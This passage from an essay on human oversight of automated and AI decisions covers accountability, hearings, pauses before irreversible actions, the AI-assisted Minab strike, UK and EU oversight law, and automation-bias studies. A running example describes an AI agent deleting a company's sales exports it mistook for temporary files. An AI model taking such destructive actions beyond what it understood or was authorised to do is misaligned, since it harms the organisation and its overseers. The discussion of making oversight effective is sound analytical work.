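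The usual reply is that blame should be in proportion to control. An approver should answer for a decision only to the extent that they had the information, time and authority to refuse it, while the people who set the pace or chose the software should answer for those choices. With this reply, the argument holds only where the approver has real control, which the law doesn't always ensure. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in effect requires a human in the loop for some automated decisions but gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of the review.

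Blame can also shift from the person to the machine. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations to risk predictions changed judges' bail decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright studied a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. One explanation is that judges have less to fear from a mistake if the algorithm recommended the same decision. If so, the recommendation weakens the incentive that responsibility is supposed to create, even though the judge remains formally responsible.

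Stronger public accountability doesn't necessarily improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Accountability may still be valuable for its own sake, since a victim can deserve an explanation even if giving one prevents no future harm.

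### People affected by a decision deserve a hearing

Another argument is about what an organisation owes to the person whose life a decision affects:

1. A person whom a decision seriously affects should be able to give reasons against it.
2. This is worthwhile only if the decision-maker can understand those reasons, change the decision and explain the outcome.
3. Only a person can do all of this.

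It would follow that anyone facing such a decision has a claim to a human decision-maker.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that shows the argument's appeal. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

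Some law already limits reliance on automation in high-stakes decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that rely solely on automated processing. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score could not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community.

Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision and finds that none justifies it in general: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the complaint that machine decisions are not properly reasoned or tailored to the individual, and harm to others. Huq also argues that human and machine decisions differ less than they first appear to. Because people take part in designing and using these systems, the dispute is about when people should be involved.

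Huq's alternative is usually a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people who score 20% go on to do what it predicts. Huq uses the example of Flint, Michigan, to show that insisting on human judgement can lead to worse results. Under pressure from the community, the city dropped a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes, and the people who took over the decisions found far fewer.

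Calibration alone would not have solved Taylor's problem, however, because it describes how a score performs over many people. If a background check confuses one applicant in 10,000 with somebody else, its scores may still be well calibrated, but that applicant needs a way to report the mistake and get it corrected.

It is less clear than it was in 2020 that an applicant's objection must go to a person. A language model can now read a letter of appeal and respond to each point in it, and an organisation could give the model the power to change the decision. Human decision-makers also do not always engage with people's reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence. A human referee would review each draft and sign it if they agreed. The plan aimed to cut the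 ruling process from three hours to five minutes. The referee would formally make the decision, but five minutes leaves little time to consider a disputed claim.

The argument's weakest premise is that only a person can respond to reasons. Defenders of the argument can say that being heard means persuading someone who understands what it is like to lose a home or an income, and that a fluent reply is no substitute. Public opinion also matters, since broad political support has helped justify new human rights in the past (Shany, 2023). That support may not last. *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) suggests that people may eventually demand government decisions made by AI.

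Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't require a person to approve every decision in advance. An applicant who can explain a mistake to somebody with the authority and time to correct it has had a hearing, even if software made the first decision. This is close to the UK's current safeguards for most significant automated decisions. The argument applies only to decisions about people, so it gives no reason to make an agent wait for approval before deleting old files.

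### A pause keeps options open

The fourth argument concerns actions that nobody can undo:

1. An irreversible action rules out every alternative, while waiting leaves the action available.
2. During a pause, someone may learn that the action would be a mistake.
3. Waiting costs less than the expected loss that it prevents.

An organisation should pause before an irreversible action and let a person decide, because pausing preserves the ability to choose later, with better information. Economists call this benefit option value.

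A pause pays for itself when

p × q × L > D

where p and L are the chance of harm and the loss, as in the review rule, q is the chance that someone discovers the harm during the pause and stops the action, and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose there is a 1% chance that deleting a folder would cause a loss of $200,000, and a 30% chance that somebody would object within a week of seeing a notice about it. Waiting a week prevents an expected loss of $600. If keeping the folder for that week costs $20, the pause is clearly worthwhile.

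Unlike the review rule, this calculation doesn't require anyone to judge the command correctly on sight. A colleague who happens to need the folder can provide the information. But the length of the pause matters. A one-week pause would have saved the sales exports only if someone had seen the notice and recognised what was in the folder within that week.

The main objection is that waiting often changes the situation, and some of the harm it does is also irreversible. Detaining a defendant while a court gathers more information can do lasting harm, even though the court can release them later. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* cites earlier research which found that detained defendants lose about $30,000 in earnings and government benefits alone. Waiting for approval in an emergency, as in the hospital example, can do lasting harm as well.

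The argument can accommodate this by counting irreversible losses from waiting as well as from acting, but it then favours whichever option leaves the most room for later correction, which is not always waiting. The argument also does not always require a person. A timer can enforce a holding period, and another program can check whether a folder has been used recently. A person is necessary only when people are more likely than software to find or understand the information that would change the decision.

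### What each argument requires of the reviewer

A human reviewer's value for correcting errors depends almost entirely on what share of harmful actions they catch and how many good actions they block. The review rule earlier used a measured catch rate of 13.6%. The other arguments for leaving decisions to a person depend less directly on the catch rate.

| Argument | Does the reviewer have to catch errors? | What else it requires |
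|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Yes, and more often than they introduce new ones | Usually, information that the machine lacks |
| Accountability | Not in every case, but they need a fair chance to | The power to refuse |
| A hearing | Not without help, since the affected person can point out the error | Time to listen and authority to change the result |
| Caution about the irreversible | Somebody or something must discover the error during the pause | A delay that costs less than the loss it prevents |

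A low catch rate still affects who can be held accountable. If reviewers given the same screen and two minutes miss 86% of harmful actions, it is hard to blame any one of them for a miss, and the failure is mainly evidence against whoever designed the review. A hearing is different because the applicant supplies the missing information. A reviewer who would never have noticed an error in Taylor's file might correct it quickly after Taylor explained it.

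### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The case tests all four arguments because the US military had used AI in choosing targets, and a person probably approved the strike.

Most public information about the cause comes from unnamed officials. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. Military databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The military entered this record into Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, which recommended the site for attack on the first day. Some staff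 expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory records, although it isn't clear why. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes.

Satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch, and the school had its own website. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

The UN mission found that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission also found the failure to update the records and verify the target went beyond negligence and amounted to recklessness. The White House and the State Department reject the mission's report.

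Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Amnesty International USA cites an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the company's AI had helped to select targets in Iran, and criticises him for shifting the blame to an unnamed human who makes the final decision.

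The public doesn't know who approved the Minab strike, what information that person saw or how long they had to consider it. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called for the findings in July, but the Pentagon had still not published them by late October. In October, David Petraeus, a retired US general, said that a person had made the final call, which *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) presents as his own assessment.

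The error-correction argument assumes that people and software make different mistakes. If the reported findings are right, that premise fails here, because the software and the people who relied on it both used the same outdated record. A person who looked at the school's website could have caught the error. The analyst who noted the changes in 2019 had done so years before the strike, but the information never reached the people who prepared the target. Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly added a feature that looks for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

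If Petraeus is right, a person made the decision to strike, yet nobody had publicly answered for it eight months later. Matthias's responsibility gap doesn't explain this, because an old database entry is an ordinary, foreseeable fault and particular people had the job of keeping it up to date. Elish's objection is more relevant, because an inquiry could blame the officer who approved the target and overlook those who set the pace of the campaign or cut the staff who might have checked the target. Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm teams across the Defense Department had shrunk by about 90%, and that the team at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site before the launch.

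The children in Minab could not have argued against the strike, so the case for a hearing applies only indirectly. The nearest equivalent was a specialist whose job was to represent civilians' interests. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the military should not base targeting decisions solely on automated recommendations. A person's approval may have met that condition in Minab without anyone considering whether the building was a school.

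The clearest reason for a human check is that some decisions can't be undone. Human Rights Watch notes that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves not to be military. The building was not going to move, although only the military could say what it would have lost by leaving the building off the first day's list. A pause would have helped only if someone had used it to check the target. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If an analyst needed an hour to compare each site with recent images and public maps, 25 analysts could have checked 1,000 sites in a 40-hour week.

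## What makes human validation meaningful

An engineer who approves a deletion without looking at the folder has validated it in name only. Human validation is meaningful when the reviewer would probably have stopped the action if it had been harmful in a way that the review exists to prevent. Five things have to be true of the reviewer:

- They have the power to change the outcome before the decision takes effect.
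- They can see information that doesn't come only from the system under review.
- They have enough time and can keep their attention on the case.
- They are competent to recognise an error.
- They intend to do the job, which includes refusing when a refusal is unwelcome.

A reviewer stops a harmful action only if it reaches them in time, the screen shows the harm, and they have time to read the information properly, recognise the problem and are willing to refuse. Modest weaknesses in several of these conditions can add up to a poor review. Suppose that 100 harmful actions need approval and 95 reach the reviewer in time. The screen shows the harm in 80% of those, which leaves 76. The reviewer has time to read the information properly in 70% of the remaining cases (53), recognises the problem in 90% of those (48), and is willing to refuse in 90% of those (43). The overall catch rate is only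 43%, even though no single rate is below 70%. Perfect competence would raise it to just 48%, while enough time in every case would raise it to 62%, so an organisation that responds to every failure with more training may be working on the wrong condition.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, derive similar conditions from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They propose four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

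Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives a person only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace where nobody acts on their objections. An unattractive option is still real, so someone who can halt a production line has causal power even if halting it would cause a lot of trouble.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and how to reduce it. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. People can lose it through exhaustion, or through boredom when, for example, they supervise a fleet of self-driving vehicles and almost nothing happens. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. A racist who oversees university admissions software could have the other three and use them to reject good candidates of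 colour.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of this definition because they regard it as something that helps a person meet the four conditions, and they treat time similarly. A reviewer with a few seconds may not learn enough, and one with a split second may not even manage to press the button. But it is useful for an organisation to check competence and time separately, because it provides competence through hiring and training, and time through staffing levels.

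On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. Effective oversight is therefore moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. In these terms, Elish's moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed despite lacking at least one of these three conditions, such as an engineer who approved a deletion without being able to see the folder.

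The definition is easier to apply after a failure than before one. It requires "sufficient" knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much that is, since a factory robot and an admissions tool require different knowledge. After a reviewer misses a harmful action, people can conclude that the reviewer didn't know enough. To find out beforehand whether its reviewers know enough, the organisation has to test whether they catch errors.

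### Human control without a reviewer

People may control a self-driving car in a morally important sense even though nobody approves each turn of the wheel. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out what this kind of control requires, starting from the debate about autonomous weapons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires that the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that every outcome can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who properly understands the system and the moral issues it raises.

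The agent that deleted the sales exports did not meet the tracking condition, because it responded to the engineer's wish for free space but not to the company's reasons for keeping its financial records. If nobody involved understood that the agent might delete business files it couldn't identify, the tracing condition was not met either.

Sterz and colleagues assess a person, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess the whole arrangement of people and machines. An organisation can therefore meet one standard without the other. Suppose a finance director understands an agent's weaknesses and lets it pay only verified suppliers, and the agent stops whenever an invoice doesn't match an order. The agent responds to the director's reasons and the director can answer for the results, so the payments may be under meaningful human control even though nobody validates them.

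The opposite case is a loan officer who has the whole file, plenty of time and full authority, but works with a score based only on the applicant's postcode. The officer can oversee the score effectively, but it responds to hardly any of the bank's legitimate reasons for lending or refusing. Whether this arrangement meets the tracking condition depends on whether "the system" means the software alone or the software together with the officer.

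The conditions of Sterz and colleagues are better for testing whether a particular approval is meaningful. Tracking and tracing are more useful for the hundreds of actions that nobody approves, because they direct attention to the people who designed the agent and decided what it may do.

### The UK test

UK data protection law now relies on a similar distinction. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which took effect on February 5, 2026, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Samiul Huq (2026) notes in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the UK safeguards for automated decisions, even if AI materially influenced it.

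A rejected job applicant can therefore lose some legal protection because a manager was involved. That is reasonable if the manager really considered the application. If the manager only clicked a button and the employer calls this meaningful involvement, the applicant gets neither a human decision nor the safeguards that should replace one.

The ICO's draft guidance of March 31, 2026 gives five tests. The person involved should:

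- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The person should meet these tests for every decision about an individual. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks are still solely automated. The person must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should keep a record of that involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count. In one of the ICO's examples of a decision that passes, a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, but an HR manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning.

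Employers often overestimate their involvement. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its work on recruitment, reports that most employers believed their software only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using it to make solely automated ones. In its case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, so two candidates for the same job can receive legally different kinds of decision. It contrasts this with a recruiter who weighs every candidate's score, answers and other evidence, such as CVs, before deciding.

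The guidance was still not final in mid-November 2026. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) labels it a draft and keeps the previous version available until the new one is final. The consultation closed on May 29, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. On November 13, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The definition in Article 22A is already law, but the five tests are the ICO's proposed interpretation of it.

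The rules for agents may become more detailed. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes an ICO call for evidence on how organisations apply data protection law to agents. The answers will inform a statutory code of practice, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

### What EU law requires

In the EU, both the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems affect what counts as adequate human review.

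Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, recounts how EU data protection authorities in 2017 interpreted the restriction on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. They wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", so the restriction still applies if somebody approves every score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

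This complicates the loan example, in which the score was only a recommendation because an officer made the final decision. If the bank buys its scores from a credit agency and its officers nearly always follow them, the agency may already have made the legally important decision.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises a GDPR case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch regulator found that Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had not told drivers enough about the process. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber has since stopped the violations and has appealed the fine. Because the regulator found that the decisions were fully automated, the case doesn't settle how much human review would have been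 enough.

Article 14 of the AI Act is more specific about what reviewers need. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
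- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification made by remote biometric software, such as face recognition, before an organisation acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

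The UK draft and the AI Act cover much of the same ground, but both have gaps:

| Condition | ICO's draft guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Authority to change the decision before it applies | Ability to override the output or stop the system |
| Information | Relevant data and factors behind the decision | The system's limitations and the meaning of its output |
| Time and attention | Active review of every decision, but no minimum time | Awareness of automation bias, but no minimum time |
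| Competence | Training and suitable qualifications | Competence and training |
| Intention | No separate test | No direct equivalent |

Sterz and colleagues describe the list in Article 14 as a loose collection. Its items range from a stop button, which is very concrete, to a proper understanding of the system's limitations, which could mean many things. It covers automation bias but not exhaustion or other biases, and the system's output but not its input. For example, a reviewer who understands what a risk score of 80 means can still miss that the software calculated it from the wrong person's file.

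Neither text sets a minimum catch rate. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which Sterz and colleagues interpret as a threshold the measures must reach, but it leaves much of the detail to technical standards and the courts.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, having a loan officer sign each refusal wouldn't exempt a bank's credit-scoring software from these duties.

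### A clerk who pays for disagreeing

A clerk in a benefits office can agree with the software in one click. The clerk may also overrule it, but has to write a report each time, and the extra work counts against a monthly speed target.

The clerk has causal power because overriding the system is still possible, but the penalty weakens the clerk's intention to do so. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may hold back when they doubt they can explain it well. The clerk will probably still correct glaring errors but let doubtful cases through, where a person's judgement is often most useful.

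On paper, this clerk has the authority that the ICO's draft requires. An older proposal was more explicit. Under that proposal, according to the law blog Data Protection Report, reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, and organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed the cases. Frequent agreement alone proves little, because even a perfect reviewer would agree 99% of the time with software that is right 99% of the time.

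The office should still scrutinize overrides, since most of the bail judges discussed earlier made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm. It could ask for the same short explanation whether the clerk agrees or disagrees, and leave overrides out of the speed target.

An overseer's incentives can also conflict when no penalty is involved. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must both hire the best candidates and correct unfairness in the hiring software. If the only way to correct it is to interview people who look less suitable, the manager has a reason to leave it uncorrected. Giving the two tasks to different people would remove the conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers can't stop an overseer with bad intentions from doing the job badly, but that motivating and satisfying work may make good intentions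 more likely.

### A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary

Suppose the scaffold had shown the engineer only the agent's own description of its command, "Remove 300 GB of obsolete temporary files". If the agent had mistaken the sales exports for temporary files, its description would contain the same mistake, and the engineer could not find it by reading carefully, even with full authority, plenty of time and ten years of experience. The engineer could check only whether the agent's conclusion followed from its account of the facts.

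A listing from the operating system would solve this if it showed the names of the files and when somebody last opened them; more explanation from the agent wouldn't. The listing can be short. A complete dump of the server's records would be as useless as the summary, because the engineer couldn't read it in time. At least some of the evidence needs to reach the reviewer without passing through the agent. The strike on Minab shows that a separate screen isn't enough if the person and the software rely on the same outdated record.

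The order in which reviewers see information also matters, because people who see a machine's answer first tend to notice the facts that support it. As a remedy, Sterz and colleagues describe showing the answer only after reviewers have formed their own view. The engineer could look at the folder and decide whether the company needs it before learning that the agent wants to delete it. This takes longer and tends to make people less accepting of the system, so it makes most sense for a short list of serious decisions.

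### An expert with eleven seconds

A fraud investigator has to review 2,600 customer accounts that a bank's software has recommended closing. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about eleven seconds for each. The investigator is experienced, can see the full file, has the authority to keep an account open and wants to do the job well.

Eleven seconds is sometimes long enough. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when somebody sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. The danger is visible at once, and the response is obvious. Neither is true when an investigator reviews a year of bank transactions. If a proper review takes two minutes, an investigator can do 240 a day, and the bank needs 11 investigators to cover all 2,600 accounts.

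Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, observes in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review.

A bank that can't afford 11 investigators could have one investigator review 240 accounts properly and treat the other 2,360 closures as automated. Customers whose closures were treated as automated would keep the UK safeguards for automated decisions, such as the right to contest the result. That is better for them than an eleven-second review by an expert, which would give the bank a reason to deny them those rights.

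The bank would still have to choose the 240. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which software proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the correct one. The software acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For some tasks, people and software together are more accurate when the person has to choose from the set. The technique directs attention to cases in which the software is uncertain, so it doesn't help much when the software is confidently wrong.

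### A careful veto that comes too late

A company's treasurer thoroughly checks every large payment, but the agent sends the payments at noon and the treasurer reads the file at two o'clock. The treasurer meets every condition for meaningful validation except power over the outcome, because the money has already gone. The check is therefore a review after the fact, even if the company calls it approval.

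A late review can still serve a legal purpose. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, distinguishes two roles of human review in data protection law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is also a duty for organisations. If a benefits office reviews a refusal after sending it, the review may fulfil the claimant's right to human intervention, but the refusal was still an automated decision.

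A veto can come too late even when it formally precedes the decision. Suppose an agent negotiates with a supplier for a week, promises customers delivery dates that depend on the deal, and only then asks a manager to approve the contract. The manager can refuse, but refusing would mean breaking those promises. The agent should have asked for approval before making its first promise, even though signing the contract looks like the more important step.

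### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Green makes the best-known case against simply requiring human oversight. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies rest on an assumption that nobody has examined, namely that people can oversee algorithms effectively. As Sterz and colleagues recount, Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world. The argument runs as follows:

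1. Policies often allow governments to use a flawed algorithm on condition that a person oversees it.
2. People often can't provide the oversight that these policies assume.
3. The condition makes the algorithm look acceptable without correcting its flaws.

Requiring oversight can legitimise systems that a government should not use at all. Suppose an algorithm makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 1,000 of them wrong, which a regulator considers unacceptable. The agency adds a reviewer, and everyone assumes the reviewer will catch 90% of the errors and leave 100. If the reviewer actually catches 20%, 800 remain. Without the reviewer, the regulator would have banned the algorithm and none of these errors would have happened.

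Organisations often introduce AI because they think human experts make too many mistakes, and then ask the same experts to catch the AI's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues, following earlier critics, point out this irony.

The objection is stronger against some laws than others. Under the AI Act, a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a token reviewer, because the system remains high-risk and its other obligations still apply. In the UK, the specific safeguards for automated decisions don't apply when a human is meaningfully involved, so an employer has an incentive to describe a cursory review as meaningful involvement. The ICO's findings on recruitment are what we would expect from Green's argument.

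Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on human oversight as mixed and cite studies in which people did catch automated systems' errors. They warn against either dismissing oversight or requiring it by law without a clear idea of what makes it effective.

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, not merely that it exists. The public should then be able to examine and approve that justification.

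An organisation could test how well its reviewers catch errors by inserting known errors into a normal day's cases and counting how many the reviewers stop. The reviewers would need to work with their usual screen, caseload and time limit, because an expert who does well in a quiet room may do badly with eleven seconds per case. The test would also have to count the good decisions that reviewers wrongly block. It would need a fairly large number of planted errors, because catching 40 of 50 gives a measured catch rate of 80% with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%.

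An organisation can test reviewers by planting errors and measuring how many they catch, but it can plant only errors that somebody has thought of. A good result is therefore weak evidence of how reviewers would handle a new kind of failure. A small company may not be able to afford repeated tests, although several companies that use the same software could share the cost. The catch rate also doesn't measure whether an applicant received a proper hearing, and providing one can be a reason to involve humans even when they prevent few errors.

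These limits are reasons to ask for further evidence, such as records of how long reviewers spend on each case and what happens to reviewers who refuse. The limits don't justify assuming that oversight works. An organisation that can't show that its reviewers make a difference should have to justify its system as if nobody were reviewing it.

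## How often human reviewers catch errors

In recent experiments, people who approved or refused the actions of AI agents caught from 14% to 76% of the harmful ones. The rate depended on the information in each request, and probably on how often reviewers saw a harmful one. Automation bias explains some of the misses. Reviewers also miss errors because nothing on the screen reveals them, or because they have stopped reading.

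### Automation bias in the cockpit

Automation bias can lead to a wrong action, called an error of commission, or a missed one, called an error of omission. For example, a loan officer might refuse a sound applicant because of a low score from the software, or overlook a forged payslip because the software did not flag it.

Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attribute such errors to people using a machine's signals as a shortcut instead of actively seeking and weighing information. For example, a pilot might wait for an alert rather than check the instruments.

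*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them what to do. Each student had to respond to 100 events over eight flights. The aid failed to announce six of these events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka had warned the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right.

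Students without the aid caught 97% of the six events it failed to announce, while students with the aid caught about 59%. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the aid improved the students' overall performance. Those who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. Removing it would have made sense only if the events it got wrong mattered far more than the rest.

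Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which a false message reported an engine fire. The pilots could check five other indicators, but nearly all of them shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough evidence of a fire.

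### Laziness and justified trust

In Skitka's experiment, students with the automated aid missed far more of the same events than students without it, though they reported as much effort. This suggests that laziness doesn't explain the difference. Mental short cuts seem to be one cause of automation bias. Aviation Today reports three other explanations: people do less when they share a task, even with a computer; feel less responsible for the result; and defer to the computer as they would to an authority.

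Telling people to be careful does little about these causes. In another experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried adding a co-pilot, showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and telling students they must check every instruction. None of these measurably reduced either kind of error. Explaining automation bias to the students reduced errors of commission from an average of 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but didn't reduce errors of omission.

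A person is justified in trusting a machine when they have good reason to think it is more likely to be right than they are. Suppose a doctor reads 80% of scans correctly and a program reads 95% correctly. If the doctor can't tell which scans the program gets wrong, they will make the fewest mistakes by always following it, though they will still be wrong on 5% of scans. Trust becomes automation bias when the doctor has, or could easily get, evidence against the program's answer but follows the program anyway.

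Counting how often people follow wrong advice mixes automation bias with reasonable trust. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a measure that separates them better. People judge each case before seeing the advice, and the researchers count how often wrong advice leads them to change a correct judgement.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar method to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. In both groups, people rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The design could not detect errors of omission.

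Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

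### Advice from a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct for discrimination in an AI's advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a lender or keep the money. The researchers then used the results to train AI models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

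The researchers then asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals to choose between two applicants, 12 times each. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done. The researchers also told those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without AI they had favoured women, but with the generic AI they favoured men, and they also discriminated against Italian applicants. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

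Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. But the generic AI influenced more than 5,700 choices in the same direction, so even a weak influence reversed the gender gap.

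The experiment does not measure how often reviewers catch errors, because no single choice was clearly an error. However, a warning about discrimination did not make the professionals more sceptical of the advice. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

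### Biased advice about equally good candidates

AI advice had a much stronger effect in the experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). In each round, the 528 participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. Participants completed the first round without AI. In later rounds, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI whose racial preferences the researchers had set.

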